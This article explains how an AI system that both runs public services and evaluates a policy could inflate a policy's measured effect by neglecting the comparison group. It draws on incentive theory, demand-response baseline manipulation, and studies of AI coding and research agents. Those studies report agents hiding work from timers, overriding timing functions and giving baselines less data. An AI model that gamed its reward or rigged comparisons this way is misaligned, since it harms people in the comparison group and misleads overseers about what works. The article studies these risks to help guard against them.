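# Degraded or contaminated control groups in policy experiments run by an AI planner

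## What a comparison group is for and how a planner can affect it

In a policy experiment, some people or places, called the treatment group, receive a new policy. Others, called the comparison group, control group or control arm, receive the services they would have had anyway. If the treatment group does better, and the policy is the only difference between the groups, then the policy caused the better results.

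Governments have begun to hand parts of their administration to AI agents, software systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. One such system could in time choose a new policy, run the experiment that tests it, and run some or all of the existing services on which the comparison group depends. "Planner" here means an AI system in that position. A planner can get a good result by finding a policy that helps people or by letting the comparison group do worse. It might do the latter on purpose, or only because it sent its best staff elsewhere and nobody noticed.

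### Why an experiment needs a comparison group

Suppose a city has 50 districts, each with an office that helps unemployed people look for work. Under the usual services, 40% of clients find a job within six months. The city introduces a coaching scheme, and half a year later the figure is 42%. The coaching may have caused the increase, but there are other possible explanations. A new warehouse may have created jobs. The offices may have had an unusually bad half-year just before the scheme began, so some recovery was likely anyway (statisticians call this regression to the mean). Or the offices that took up coaching may have been the more motivated ones, which would have improved without it.

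Conditions can change a lot during an experiment. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites German social courts that largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in caseload in 2025. If one of those courts had reformed its procedures that January and compared waiting times before and after, the difference would have combined the effect of the reform with the effect of the extra claims.

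A comparison group helps because the warehouse and the flood of claims reach it too. Whatever happens to everyone drops out when the evaluator subtracts one group's results from the other's. For that to work the groups have to be alike to begin with, and the most dependable way to make them alike is to draw lots. Stephen Bell and Laura Peck, evaluators at the research firm Abt Associates, explain the logic in an article that defends wider use of such trials. As Bell and Peck (2016), in *On the Feasibility of Extending Social Experiments to Wider Applications*, describe it, random assignment evens out the characteristics that researchers measured and also the ones they did not, apart from chance differences that shrink as the sample grows. (Fifty districts is not a large sample, so some chance difference will remain in this city.)

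A comparison group can reveal unwelcome results. Bell and Peck recall the evaluation of the US Job Training Partnership Act, a 1990s programme meant to get unemployed people into work. Young people in the programme took longer to start a job than those the lottery had kept out, possibly because they were holding out for the attractive job they expected the programme to find them. Without a comparison group, administrators would have seen young people train and later find work, and might well have called the programme a success.

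Bell and Peck set three conditions for a control group that accurately represents the world without the new policy. It must contain the same kind of people or organisations as the treatment group, apart from chance differences. The new policy must not affect it. In every other respect, it must operate in the same policy, economic and social environment.

A lottery makes the people in the two groups alike only on the day of the draw. Over the following months, whoever runs things has to keep the policy's effects away from the comparison group and keep the two groups' surroundings equal. Bell and Peck warn that a sound experiment "takes more than a random number generator", and they mostly have familiar problems in mind, such as when members of the control group get into the programme or researchers lose track of people before recording how they fared. A planner that runs the usual services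 as well can also change the comparison group's surroundings through its own decisions.

### The job-support experiment

The imaginary city can now run its test properly. It draws lots among the 50 districts:

- 20 districts get the new coaching scheme and form the treatment group.
- 20 districts keep the usual services and form the comparison group.
- 10 outside districts go to a separate operator, which gives the city something to check the comparison group against.

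The planner writes the staff rosters, divides the budget and books the appointments for offices in both the treatment and comparison districts. With the coaching scheme, 42% of clients find work within six months, compared with the 40% who would have done so without it. Nobody in the city knows this true effect of 2 percentage points, which the experiment is meant to estimate.

What the city will see is the measured effect:

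measured effect = average outcome in the treatment group − average outcome in the comparison group

If all goes well, that is 42 − 40 = 2 points. It helps to break the two averages into their parts. Let *b* stand for the share of clients who would have found work under usual services had there been no experiment and no change in the local economy, *e* for the effect of outside events on every district, and *t* for the true effect of the coaching. Let *s* stand for any change that the experiment itself causes in the comparison group's outcomes. Then, leaving chance differences aside,

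measured effect = (*b* + *e* + *t*) − (*b* + *e* + *s*) = *t* − *s*

The purpose of a comparison group is to cancel out the effects of outside events, but it does not cancel out *s*, the experiment's effect on the comparison group itself. If the experiment lowers that group's results, *s* is negative and the measured effect is larger than the true effect.

Reading the measured effect as the true effect therefore means taking *s* to be zero, which requires two assumptions. The first is that the comparison group receives usual services, meaning what it would have received without the experiment. These may differ from what the offices provided last year. A budget cut that the city had already planned for every office is part of usual services, but a cut that the planner makes to the comparison offices to pay for the coaching is not. The second assumption is that treating one group leaves outcomes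 in the other unchanged. Statisticians call this "no interference", and it can fail even where every comparison office keeps its full staff and budget.

### Degradation and contamination

Degradation means that usual services in the comparison group become worse than they would have been without the experiment. For example, experienced advisers might move to the coaching districts, so that clients elsewhere wait three weeks for an appointment instead of one.

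Contamination is the wider term and covers anything the experiment causes that reaches the comparison group, whether harmful or helpful. Harmful contamination lowers the comparison group's outcomes. For example, coached clients might take vacancies that clients in the next district would otherwise have filled, even though the offices there work as before. This is also a spillover, which occurs when treating some people or places affects the outcomes of others. Helpful contamination raises the comparison group's outcomes, as when advisers in the comparison districts hear how the coaching works and start doing it themselves.

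Strictly, degradation is a form of harmful contamination, since the experiment causes it. It deserves its own name because it happens through services that the planner controls directly, and somebody else could in principle inspect the rosters, budgets and waiting times involved.

The table shows how each would change the city's result. The sizes of the shifts are only illustrative.

| What happens | Treatment districts | Comparison districts | Measured effect |
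|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| Degradation costs the comparison group 3 points | 42% | 37% | 5 points |
| Harmful contamination through lost vacancies costs it 1 point | 42% | 39% | 3 points |
| Helpful contamination through borrowed methods adds 1 point | 42% | 41% | 1 point |
| The coaching is useless and degradation costs 2 points | 40% | 38% | 2 points |

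In the last row, a useless scheme combined with a modest decline in usual services produces the same measured effect as a scheme that works, which should worry anyone judging such an experiment. The treatment group's 40% might look suspicious beside last year's figure, but a slightly weaker labour market would explain it, and the comparison group was included to allow for such changes. The measured effect can also be correct by accident. If degradation lowers the comparison group's result by 2 points and borrowed methods raise it by 2 points, the errors cancel even though both assumptions have failed.

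Shifts of this size matter because social programmes tend to have small true effects. Bell and Peck quote the sociologist Peter Rossi's half-serious "Iron Law of Evaluation", under which the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero. If a policy improves an outcome by 2 points, a 2-point change in the comparison group either doubles the apparent benefit or reduces it to zero, depending on its direction.

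Degradation also undermines the usual ethical case for having a comparison group. Bell and Peck argue that a lottery cannot be presumed to wrong the people who lose it, because nobody yet knows whether the new programme helps. That seems right as long as the losers keep the services they would have had anyway. Once the planner degrades those services, people in the comparison districts are worse off, and uncertainty about whether coaching works does not justify that harm.

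### When the evaluator also runs the usual services

Ordinary evaluators seldom have much power over a comparison group. According to Glennerster's *The Practicalities of Running Randomized Evaluations*, research groups such as MDRC, Abt and Mathematica did most of the evaluation of government programmes in the first wave of American social experiments, in the 1960s and 1970s. Such a group may design the lottery and collect the data, but it does not decide how many advisers work at an office in the comparison group.

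The later wave of experiments that Glennerster describes often paired academics with a charity or company that delivered the new programme. These partners have a stake in the result, and Glennerster observes that many start out wanting an expert to certify that their programme is very successful. They can also disturb the comparison group or help protect it. During a trial of small loans in a large Indian city, credit officers of the lender Spandana went into some control areas to recruit clients, and stopped only when Padmaja Reddy of Spandana intervened. In Bangladesh, staff of the Bangladesh Development Society noticed girls from surrounding communities coming to a programme's activities and, without being asked, explained to those communities that this could contaminate the control group.

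In both cases the programme reached people who were meant to go without it. If the loans or the activities did any good, this would have made them look less effective than they were, so the organisation's carelessness worked against its own interest in a good result. Neither case depended on the organisation controlling the comparison group's ordinary services, since a lender can operate in a control area by mistake but does not run the other lenders there.

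A closer human parallel is a government department that tests changes to its own services. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs the country's jobcentres. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes an experiment in which the department is testing whether work coaches who specialise in one sector of the economy can give claimants more tailored help. Any claimants in the trial's comparison group will also see coaches who work for the department.

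Departments already both design trials and staff the offices in them, but the planner joins these two jobs more closely. In a large department, the people who design a trial are rarely the people who write the roster for a particular office, and a manager who loses three advisers to another team's pilot is likely to complain. In the imaginary city, one system does both jobs for 40 districts and can revise the rosters every day. It can favour the treatment districts from the start, though whether it has any reason to do so depends on what its reward is tied to. It may also be keeping the records that would show what it did.

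### What AI agents do in government in late 2026

No government appears to have given an AI system this whole combination of tasks. The nearest stated ambition comes from the United Arab Emirates, whose prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan in April 2026 to move half of the government's sectors and services to AI agents within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he said that AI would manage operations and "even evaluate results", which are the planner's two roles.

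Actual use is more modest so far. *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a survey by the state news agency WAM, describes agents that renew trade licences, connect electricity and water, and take payment for traffic fines, along with assistants for procurement and tax auditing. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs what it does. It also quotes the UAE's minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, as calling any agent's decision that would affect someone's livelihood "a red line". Read literally, that limit would rule out a planner in charge of job support.

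Two British projects are closer to the example in subject, but their AI tools have much less authority. From January 2027, government engineers will build AI tools in the Liverpool City Region to help 16- to 24-year-olds into jobs and training. Trained professionals will make every decision about a young person's support, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026). The national employment service is also developing Work Hub, an AI assistant that gives guidance on careers and job applications. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Free careers support now available through Jobcentres* describes it as an additional tool alongside human advisers.

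US government agencies are adopting AI agents unevenly. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that in a survey sponsored by the software vendor ServiceNow, 53% of federal technology executives said they were exploring or piloting agents and 15% said they had put them to use. Staff at the federal health department still had no agent capabilities at work in November, according to an official cited in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*. A summary of the field by the trade outlet PYMNTS reports that Boston's chief information officer uses an agent to analyse city data and inform policy, which overlaps with the planner's job of choosing policies. It also reports that under a third of federal agencies have a documented procedure for shutting an agent down.

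The World Economic Forum's *Making Agentic AI Work for Government* (2026) ranks 70 government functions by their readiness for AI agents. Experts scored each function on what agents could contribute, then subtracted a score for difficulty and risk. Managing appointments and queues came 4th, tracking cases 11th and calculating benefits 12th. Planning and allocating budgets came 53rd, and assessing the impact of policies 68th. Governments may not follow these judgements of suitability, but if they do, agents will be running the queues at job-support offices well before anyone trusts them to evaluate a policy. If a city later added evaluation to an agent's duties, the agent would already control how long the comparison group waits.

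As of December 2026, there is no known case of an AI planner degrading or contaminating the comparison group in a public policy experiment. The evidence about this risk is indirect. It comes from mathematical models of incentives, from trials and markets run by people and firms, from online platforms, and from AI agents doing coding and research tasks.

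## Work out whether the planner gains from a worse comparison group

An AI system's reward is the number it is trained or instructed to raise. Suppose the city wants the planner to find policies that work, so it makes the measured effect the planner's reward. The measured effect then rises by a point whether the treatment group does a point better or the comparison group does a point worse.

So the planner can gain from a worse comparison group. How strong the temptation is, and what would remove it, takes more working out. The evidence here comes from mathematical models and simulations, and from people and firms in markets and laboratories. (How AI agents behave when they control a comparison is a separate matter.)

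### How 2 points become 7

Under the ordinary rosters, 42% of clients in the treatment districts find work and 40% in the comparison districts do. Now the planner moves some advisers' hours from the comparison districts to the treatment districts. Clients in the treatment districts get more appointments, and their figure rises to 44%. Clients in the comparison districts wait longer, and theirs falls to 37%. The measured effect is now 7 points, made up as follows:

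- 2 points come from the coaching scheme, which is its true effect.
- 2 points come from the extra staff in the treatment districts.
- 3 points come from neglect of the comparison districts.

The city sees only the total, which is more than three times what the coaching achieves, so the scheme appears very successful. But the average over the 40 districts has fallen from 41% to 40.5%. If each district has 1,000 clients, 200 fewer people have found work.

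A planner rewarded for the measured effect also has no reason to stop moving adviser hours from the comparison group to the treatment group. If moving one more hour raises the treatment group's average by *g* and lowers the comparison group's by *l*, the average over all 40 districts changes by (*g* − *l*)/2. A manager who cared about every client would therefore stop once *l* was larger than *g*. But the measured effect rises by *g* + *l*, so the planner would keep going. It would gain even by taking hours from the comparison group and leaving the advisers idle, since *g* would then be zero but *l* would not.

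The effect of the first few hours moved is also hard to notice in the citywide job-finding rate. If the city had spread its advisers sensibly to begin with, an extra hour of advising did about as much good in one district as in another, so *g* and *l* start out roughly equal. Moving a few hours then barely changes the citywide rate, but each hour moved raises the measured effect by about twice what an hour is worth. Even in the example, where the planner has moved many more hours than that, the citywide rate falls by half a point while the measured effect rises by 5.

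A planner can be rewarded for large measured effects even without a formal score. If the city expands only the schemes with a large measured effect, and the developer keeps whichever version of the planner gets the most schemes expanded, the measured effect indirectly becomes the reward. With a threshold, the incentive depends on the effect the planner expects to show. If the city expands any scheme that shows an effect of at least 5 points, a planner that expects to show 4 has a strong incentive to let the comparison group get worse, while one that expects to show 9 has none.

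### A test for the incentive

A commissioner can check for this problem before the experiment starts. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues set out a method that uses a causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decision, its reward and the variables in between, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it can change its reward by influencing that variable. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the reward.

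Their own example is a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The user's opinions therefore lie on a path from decision to reward, and the system may gain by shifting them, for instance by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

For the planner, the chain is easy to draw:

rosters → staffing in the comparison districts → comparison group's outcome → measured effect → reward

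The comparison group's outcome lies on the path, so the diagram allows the incentive. Whether the planner really has it depends on the numbers, and the formal definition shows how to check. Start with the agent's best available policy. Then change one variable, *X*, to the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, and leave everything else as it was. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive over *X* if, for every optimal policy,

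E[*U* with *X* as it would be under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where *U* is the reward and E stands for the expected value. Suppose the planner can choose only between the ordinary rosters and the altered ones. The altered ones are best for its reward, at 44 − 37 = 7. Now put the comparison group back where it would be under the ordinary rosters, at 40, and leave the treatment group at 44. The reward drops to 4. The two values differ, so the incentive exists, and the 3-point gap is the part of the reward that comes from neglect.

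The path test works only if the arrows are right, and it cannot show which of two incentives is stronger, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves out side effects. Suppose the city rewards the planner for the treatment group's result alone. No arrow now leads from the comparison group's outcome to the reward, so the planner has no incentive to control that outcome. But the planner still gains 2 points by moving the advisers, and the comparison group still loses 3. The city could pass the test and still end up with the same misleading 7.

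### Electricity customers who set their own baseline

The closest worked-out parallel is demand response, in which many American utilities and grid operators pay customers to use less electricity when the grid is under strain. Nobody can observe how much a customer would have used without the payment, so the programme estimates it from the customer's use on recent ordinary days. This estimate, called the baseline, serves as the comparison group. The customer's payment depends on the baseline minus actual use, and the customer controls both.

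Success in these programmes means a lower number, so the customer gains when the baseline is too high. The arithmetic is otherwise the same as for the planner, which gains when the comparison group does too badly.

Ellman and Xiao (2021), in *Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response Baselines With Uncertain Event Schedules*, work out what a profit-maximising customer does when it does not know which days will be "event days", the days on which the programme pays for reductions. Their rule for an ordinary day uses five quantities:

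- *a* is the extra electricity, in kilowatt-hours, that the customer uses that day.
- *N* is the number of ordinary days in the baseline average.
- *r* is the payment for each kilowatt-hour of apparent reduction.
- *M* is the expected number of future event days whose baseline will include today.
- *c*(*a*) is what the extra use costs the customer.

Using *a* more today raises any baseline that includes today by *a*/*N*. On each event day with such a baseline, the payment goes up by *ra*/*N*. The customer expects *M* of those days, so the extra use brings in *Mra*/*N* altogether. After subtracting the cost, the customer chooses *a* to maximise

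(*Mr*/*N*)*a* − *c*(*a*)

Take *M* = 2, *N* = 5, *r* = $1 and *c*(*a*) = 0.05*a*². Each extra kilowatt-hour then brings in 40 cents and costs 0.1*a* dollars, and the two are equal when *a* = 4. So the customer spends 80 cents to waste 4 kilowatt-hours and expects $1.60 back.

The derivation assumes a simple average and a payment that turns into a charge if the customer exceeds the baseline. Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, prove a looser version without that charge. Under any of the usual averaging rules, a customer that maximises its payoff uses at least its normal amount of electricity on ordinary days and at most its normal amount on event days. Real programmes use such rules. For example, PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, averages a customer's use on the highest four of the last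 five comparable weekdays.

Averaging over more days does not reliably fix the problem, because each day counts for less in any one baseline but enters more of them. In Ellman and Xiao's simulations, lengthening the window generally lowered inflation, but not at every step.

Ellman and Xiao also find that the customer's best choice on event days is to make the same real reduction however much it has inflated its baseline, and it collects the inflated payment as well. Their example is a hypothetical customer in a programme modelled on one in New York, which pays $3 per kilowatt-hour and expects about three event days in a summer. Allowing the customer to inflate its baseline left the real reduction unchanged but raised the customer's net benefit by 63% and the utility's cost per unit of real reduction by 50%. In the same way, a planner whose coaching works gains as much from a neglected comparison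 group as one whose coaching is useless, so a good policy will not keep the planner honest.

The electricity customer's rule applies to the planner with few changes. If the planner's reward rises by *k* for each point of measured effect, and lowering the comparison group by *x* points reduces that reward by *c*(*x*), it chooses *x* to maximise *kx* − *c*(*x*). It stops when one more point of neglect would add *k* to *c*(*x*). The customer has to pay for the power it wastes, but the planner may lose nothing, because the hours it takes from the comparison districts are useful to it in the treatment districts. Unless someone penalises neglect or limits what the planner can do to the rosters, *c*(*x*) may be negative.

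### What firms and people have done

Firms have followed this logic, sometimes deliberately. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) polices wholesale electricity markets in the United States. Its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, describes how the mill joined a demand response programme in July 2007. The programme set its baseline from five working days. From 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. on those days, the mill cut its own generator's output by about 3 megawatts and bought the difference from the grid, at a cost of roughly $10,000. It then ran the generator as usual and offered a "reduction" almost every weekday at the lowest permitted price, which the grid operator nearly always accepted.

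The rules excluded days with an accepted offer from the baseline, so the mill kept the inflated figure largely in place by making offers every day. By February 2008 it had received $379,016 for running as it always had, about 38 times what the five days had cost it. FERC ordered it to return the money and pay a $5 million penalty.

An adviser could also propose this tactic. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Competitive Energy Services, a consultancy, concerns a much larger mill at Rumford, also in Maine. The consultancy proposed that the mill turn down its generator during the baseline days. The mill and the consultancy expected this to cost about $120,000, and the consultancy's managing member told the mill that it could earn the money back within a week. The grid operator paid $36,193 on the first day. FERC fined the consultancy $7.5 million and ordered it to return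 $166,841.

Rumford settled with FERC. Lincoln and the consultancy contested the allegations and chose an immediate decision by the commission over a hearing before an administrative law judge. The two accounts are therefore FERC's findings, which no judge had tested when it set the penalties.

A few prosecuted firms do not show how common the practice is. Chen and Kleit (2016), in *Money for Nothing?*, looked for it among 71 participants near Philadelphia, including colleges, hospitals and businesses, between January 2010 and August 2011. The participants' average baseline rose by 15%, while peak demand in the area rose by only 1–2%. This gap is suggestive but not conclusive. Many small participants left during the first winter, which may have raised the average. When Chen and Kleit compared each participant with itself over time, experience in the programme was still linked to a higher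 baseline, but the link was about a tenth as large as in the simpler comparison.

Chen and Kleit's better evidence is about when participants bid. Prices are low on a cooler day after a hot spell, so an honest participant has little reason to offer a reduction. But the baseline still reflects the hot days, so a participant can be paid for using what it would have used anyway. New participants tended not to bid on such days, but they became more likely to after roughly 500 hours of taking part, perhaps three months. Chen and Kleit had no data on power use outside the paid hours, so they inferred manipulation from the bids. Still, the pattern looks like participants learning how the rule works, and a planner that adjusts its rosters every day would have many chances to learn.

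Economists have also studied what happens when people are paid for doing better than someone else. They call it sabotage when a contestant damages a rival's performance to win. *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015), a survey of this research, reports that field data are scarce outside sport because hardly anyone records sabotage. One exception it describes is a survey of Australian employees, who tended to help each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. Withholding help, such as by removing an office's advisers, is closer to what a planner might do than actively damaging the office's work.

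Experimenters can see sabotage in a laboratory. For *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) put 336 students in Germany into groups of four for 30 rounds. One student in each group acted as the employer and set the prizes, and the other three competed for them. Each competitor chose an effort level, *e*, from 0 to 100, and a sabotage level, *s*, from 0 to 50. Sabotage lowered the output of both rivals. Effort cost *e*²/70 and sabotage cost *s*²/20, and luck could raise or lower each competitor's output by up to 60. The competitor with the highest output won the larger prize.

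For selfish players who are indifferent to risk, theory predicts that effort will be 7/24 of the gap between the prizes and sabotage 1/12 of it. With a gap of 120, each player should put in 35 units of effort and 10 of sabotage. Each player has two rivals, so should lose 20 of those 35 units to their sabotage. Because both effort and sabotage are proportional to the gap, equal prizes should produce neither, and an employer who widens the gap to get more effort should also get more sabotage.

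As the theory predicts, the students worked harder and sabotaged more as the gap widened. But they were not purely selfish. Higher total pay led them to work harder but did not change how much they sabotaged. Sabotage fell when the instructions called it "sabotage" instead of presenting it as just a number to choose. It also fell when the group could exchange messages, partly because the players agreed on more equal prizes.

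A planner differs from these students in ways that could make it either less or more likely to sabotage the comparison group. The comparison districts are not its rivals, so it has no fear of losing to them and no grudge. But they cannot sabotage it in return, and an adviser's roster is not labelled "sabotage". If such a label helped restrain the students, a planner that handles neglect as a column of staff hours may lack that restraint.

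### Why no intent is needed

The mill managers knew what they were doing, but a planner could produce the same result without any plan to harm the comparison group, so an investigator would find no record of one.

*Model Predictive Control-Based Battery Scheduling and Incentives to Manipulate Demand Response* (Ellman and Xiao, 2019) simulated a year in a Honolulu home with solar panels, a battery and an automatic controller. The controller's only task was to schedule the battery to keep the household's expected net costs low, counting demand response payments. Without the demand response programme, the home drew an average of about 0.1 kilowatts from the grid in the early evening. With the programme, at $2 a month for each kilowatt of reduction, it drew 1.1 kilowatts on the days that set the baseline and sent 0.4 kilowatts back on event days. The apparent reduction was 1.5 kilowatts, and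 over 66% of it came from the inflated baseline. At $10 a month, the share was 73%.

The controller used more power on ordinary evenings because that was part of the cheapest schedule, though nobody had told it to inflate its baseline. Ellman and Xiao point out that customers with such batteries may manipulate their baselines without knowing it.

The planner's rosters could change in the same way. Suppose that each week it tries a few small changes and keeps those after which the measured effect went up. Some of the changes it keeps will improve the coaching, while others will happen to reduce staffing at the comparison offices. After half a year, those reductions could add up to a serious loss of staff, even though each step looked like ordinary scheduling and none required the planner to recognize that it was failing the comparison group's clients.

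A reviewer who looks for bad intent may find none even where the comparison group has been damaged. It is more useful to ask what the planner's reward depends on and which rosters it was free to change. These questions matter even if the planner pursues its reward imperfectly, as long as it keeps what scores well more often than what scores badly.

### Two changes to the reward

The obvious remedy is to score the planner on the average outcome across all 40 districts. Moving the advisers then lowers its score from 41 to 40.5, so it has a reason to leave them where they are. This is clearly better for the clients, but it has drawbacks for the experiment.

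If the planner is rewarded for the average across both groups, outside events no longer cancel out. When a new warehouse hires people from every district, the planner's score rises although the planner did nothing. A more serious problem is that the planner no longer has a reason to keep the two groups apart. If the coaching works, extending it to the comparison districts would raise the average from 41 to 42. That is good for the clients, but the measured effect would fall to zero and the city would conclude that the coaching is useless. This reward also doesn't stop every transfer of staff. If moving advisers to the treatment group raised its score by 4 points and lowered the comparison group's by 3, the average would rise by half a point, so the planner would go ahead, and the measured effect would be 9.

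A city might try to compromise by rewarding the average plus some fraction *w* of the measured effect. In the original example, the transfer changes this score by −0.5 + 5*w*, so the planner again gains from the transfer whenever *w* is more than 0.1.

The other remedy targets the path itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes that designers mark some variables as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A *path-specific objective* then gives the agent credit only for effects that do not pass through those variables. To compute it, the designer chooses a default action, works out what value the delicate variable would have had under that default, and scores every other action as if the variable still had that value.

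Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10 points, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific objective computes the agent's score as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

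In the city's case, the comparison group's outcome is the delicate variable and the ordinary rosters are the default. The planner's score for moving the advisers is then 44 − 40 = 4, because the calculation leaves out the comparison group's fall to 37 and so no longer includes the 3 points from neglect. Leaving the advisers alone would score only 2, so the planner still moves them to gain the 2 points that extra staff bring to the treatment districts. The comparison group still drops to 37%, and the city still measures an effect of 7 points.

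Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their method makes an agent indifferent to the delicate variable, so the agent takes no care to protect it. The method is safe only if the variable is "stable", meaning that an indifferent agent is unlikely to harm it. They tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. The method slowed this drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A comparison group that shares its advisers with the treatment group is not stable in this sense.

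The city could also block the staffing path by computing the score as if both groups had kept their ordinary staff. The table shows the planner's score under each rule. In every row, moving the advisers lowers the comparison group's real outcome from 40% to 37%.

| What the planner's score is | Advisers stay | Advisers move | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Treatment group's average | 42 | 44 | +2 |
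| Average over all 40 districts | 41 | 40.5 | −0.5 |
| That average plus a fifth of the measured effect | 41.4 | 41.9 | +0.5 |
| Path-specific, comparison outcome held at default | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Path-specific, staffing held at default too | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last rule removes the planner's reason to move advisers, but it also removes any credit for staffing the coaching well. The calculation is also difficult, because someone has to draw the right causal diagram and decide which variables are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

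The method is also circular in this case. Its default value is the outcome the comparison group would have if its usual services were left undisturbed, which is what the city set up the comparison group to measure. If the city could simulate that outcome accurately, it would hardly need the experiment. The city can instead use results from the ten outside districts as a substitute, because the planner does not run them.

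Even then, the planner has no reason to keep the advisers in place if moving them doesn't change its score. It may still move them for an unrelated reason, such as simplifying the timetable. If the city wants the advisers to stay where they are, it has to write that into the roster rules, whatever reward it chooses.

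## Judge how AI agents behave when they control a comparison

A planner scored on the measured effect would gain from a neglected comparison group, but a real AI system may or may not act on that incentive. The closest evidence comes from AI agents that write programs or carry out research. Their results also often depend on a comparison, and researchers can later read everything the agents did. None of these agents ran a public service, and they compared their results with those of a program or a statistical model, not a group of people.

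### Agents scored against a reference program

One common task is to speed up a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that most AI models use. The evaluator supplies a correct but slow reference program, the agent writes a faster replacement, and the score is a ratio:

speed-up = reference program's time ÷ agent's program's time

If the reference takes 10 milliseconds and the agent's program takes 5, the speed-up is 2. The agent can double its score by cutting its program's time to 2.5 milliseconds or by slowing the reference to 20. Slowing the reference is like degrading the comparison group in a policy experiment.

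*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on 250 such tasks, using this ratio as the reward. In an early version of the training, 82 of the 250 programs the model wrote exploited a flaw in the timing by doing some of their work where the timer did not record it. The overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. Other programs shrank the problem they were meant to solve, returned a stored answer, or delayed the calculation until the timer had stopped. Li and colleagues found that instructions to the model would not be enough to fix the timing flaw, so they changed how the evaluator measured time. With that and other safeguards, the average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median was only 1.42-fold.

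Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA saw the same behaviour in *SOL-ExecBench*. They gave agents 235 GPU problems and rejected 589 of the submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The table shows the most common exploits.

| What the agent's program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions | What it distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with fewer digits than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | The agent's own side |
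| Overrode functions such as the timer | 134 | 3.3% | The measurement |
| Hid work from the timer | 100 | 2.5% | The measurement |
| Reused an earlier answer | 67 | 1.6% | The agent's own side |

These are only the exploits that the checks caught. The most common one, working with fewer digits, is also the hardest to tell from honest engineering, because it is a normal way to speed up a program and Lin and colleagues allow it when the answers stay accurate enough.

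None of the exploits that the two studies list makes the reference program slower. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents had little opportunity. In SOL-ExecBench, the evaluator times the reference separately, and the final score depends on a private baseline program that the agent cannot touch. With *T*<sub>b</sub> for the baseline's time, *T*<sub>k</sub> for the agent's and *T*<sub>min</sub> for the shortest time the hardware could possibly allow, the score is

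(*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>min</sub>) / [(*T*<sub>k</sub> − *T*<sub>min</sub>) + (*T*<sub>b</sub> − *T*<sub>min</sub>)]

If the minimum is 50, the baseline is 100 and the agent's time is 75, the score is 50/75, or 0.67. If the baseline were 150, the same program would score 100/125, or 0.80. So an agent would gain from slowing the baseline, but its decisions can't affect it.

The separation was weaker in CUDA-L1, where the reference and the new program took turns on the same processor. CUDA-L1 still lists no exploit that attacked the reference. But one loophole was enough, and the timer was easy to exploit. If a planner writes the rosters of the comparison offices, the comparison group may be the easiest thing for it to change.

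The CUDA-L1 results also depend heavily on the choice of reference, even when nobody tampers with it. On 50 tasks that each involved a whole AI model, the trained system's programs ran on average 2.96 times as fast as the standard reference, but only 1.62 times as fast as the same reference after ordinary optimisation software had processed it.

### Research agents that build their own comparison

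Research agents often choose and build the comparison themselves. In machine learning, the usual comparison is a baseline, an existing or simpler method that the new one has to beat. (It is a different thing from the electricity customer's baseline, though it does the same job.)

In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight AI agents each attempt 100 research tasks drawn from published science. For each task, the agent had to form a hypothesis, run an experiment, write a paper and review it. An AI judge then checked the code, logs and reports from all 800 runs for 45 patterns of failure. It found a pattern labelled "Baseline-Deficit" in 374 runs (46.8%) and a qualified form of it in another 163.

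The definition covers both leaving out strong baselines and failing to do proper ablations, which are reruns with one component removed to measure its contribution. A missing ablation need not involve a weak baseline, so this result does not mean that agents rigged nearly half their comparisons. The label also seems to be applied loosely, since one of its case studies concerns an agent that spent its remaining time improving a result it had already won. Fei and colleagues class the pattern as shallow reasoning, separately from integrity failures such as gaming a metric, and they treat shallow-reasoning labels as less certain than the others.

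Still, some individual runs come close to what a commissioner should worry about. In one, an agent comparing two hourly forecasting methods gave the simpler method recent values of the quantity being forecast but withheld them from the more complex one. The simpler method's average error was 6%, compared with 49% for the complex one, and the agent concluded that complex models were unnecessary. Its own analysis showed that the value from an hour earlier was the most useful input, and it wrote in a code comment that only the simpler method would receive such inputs.

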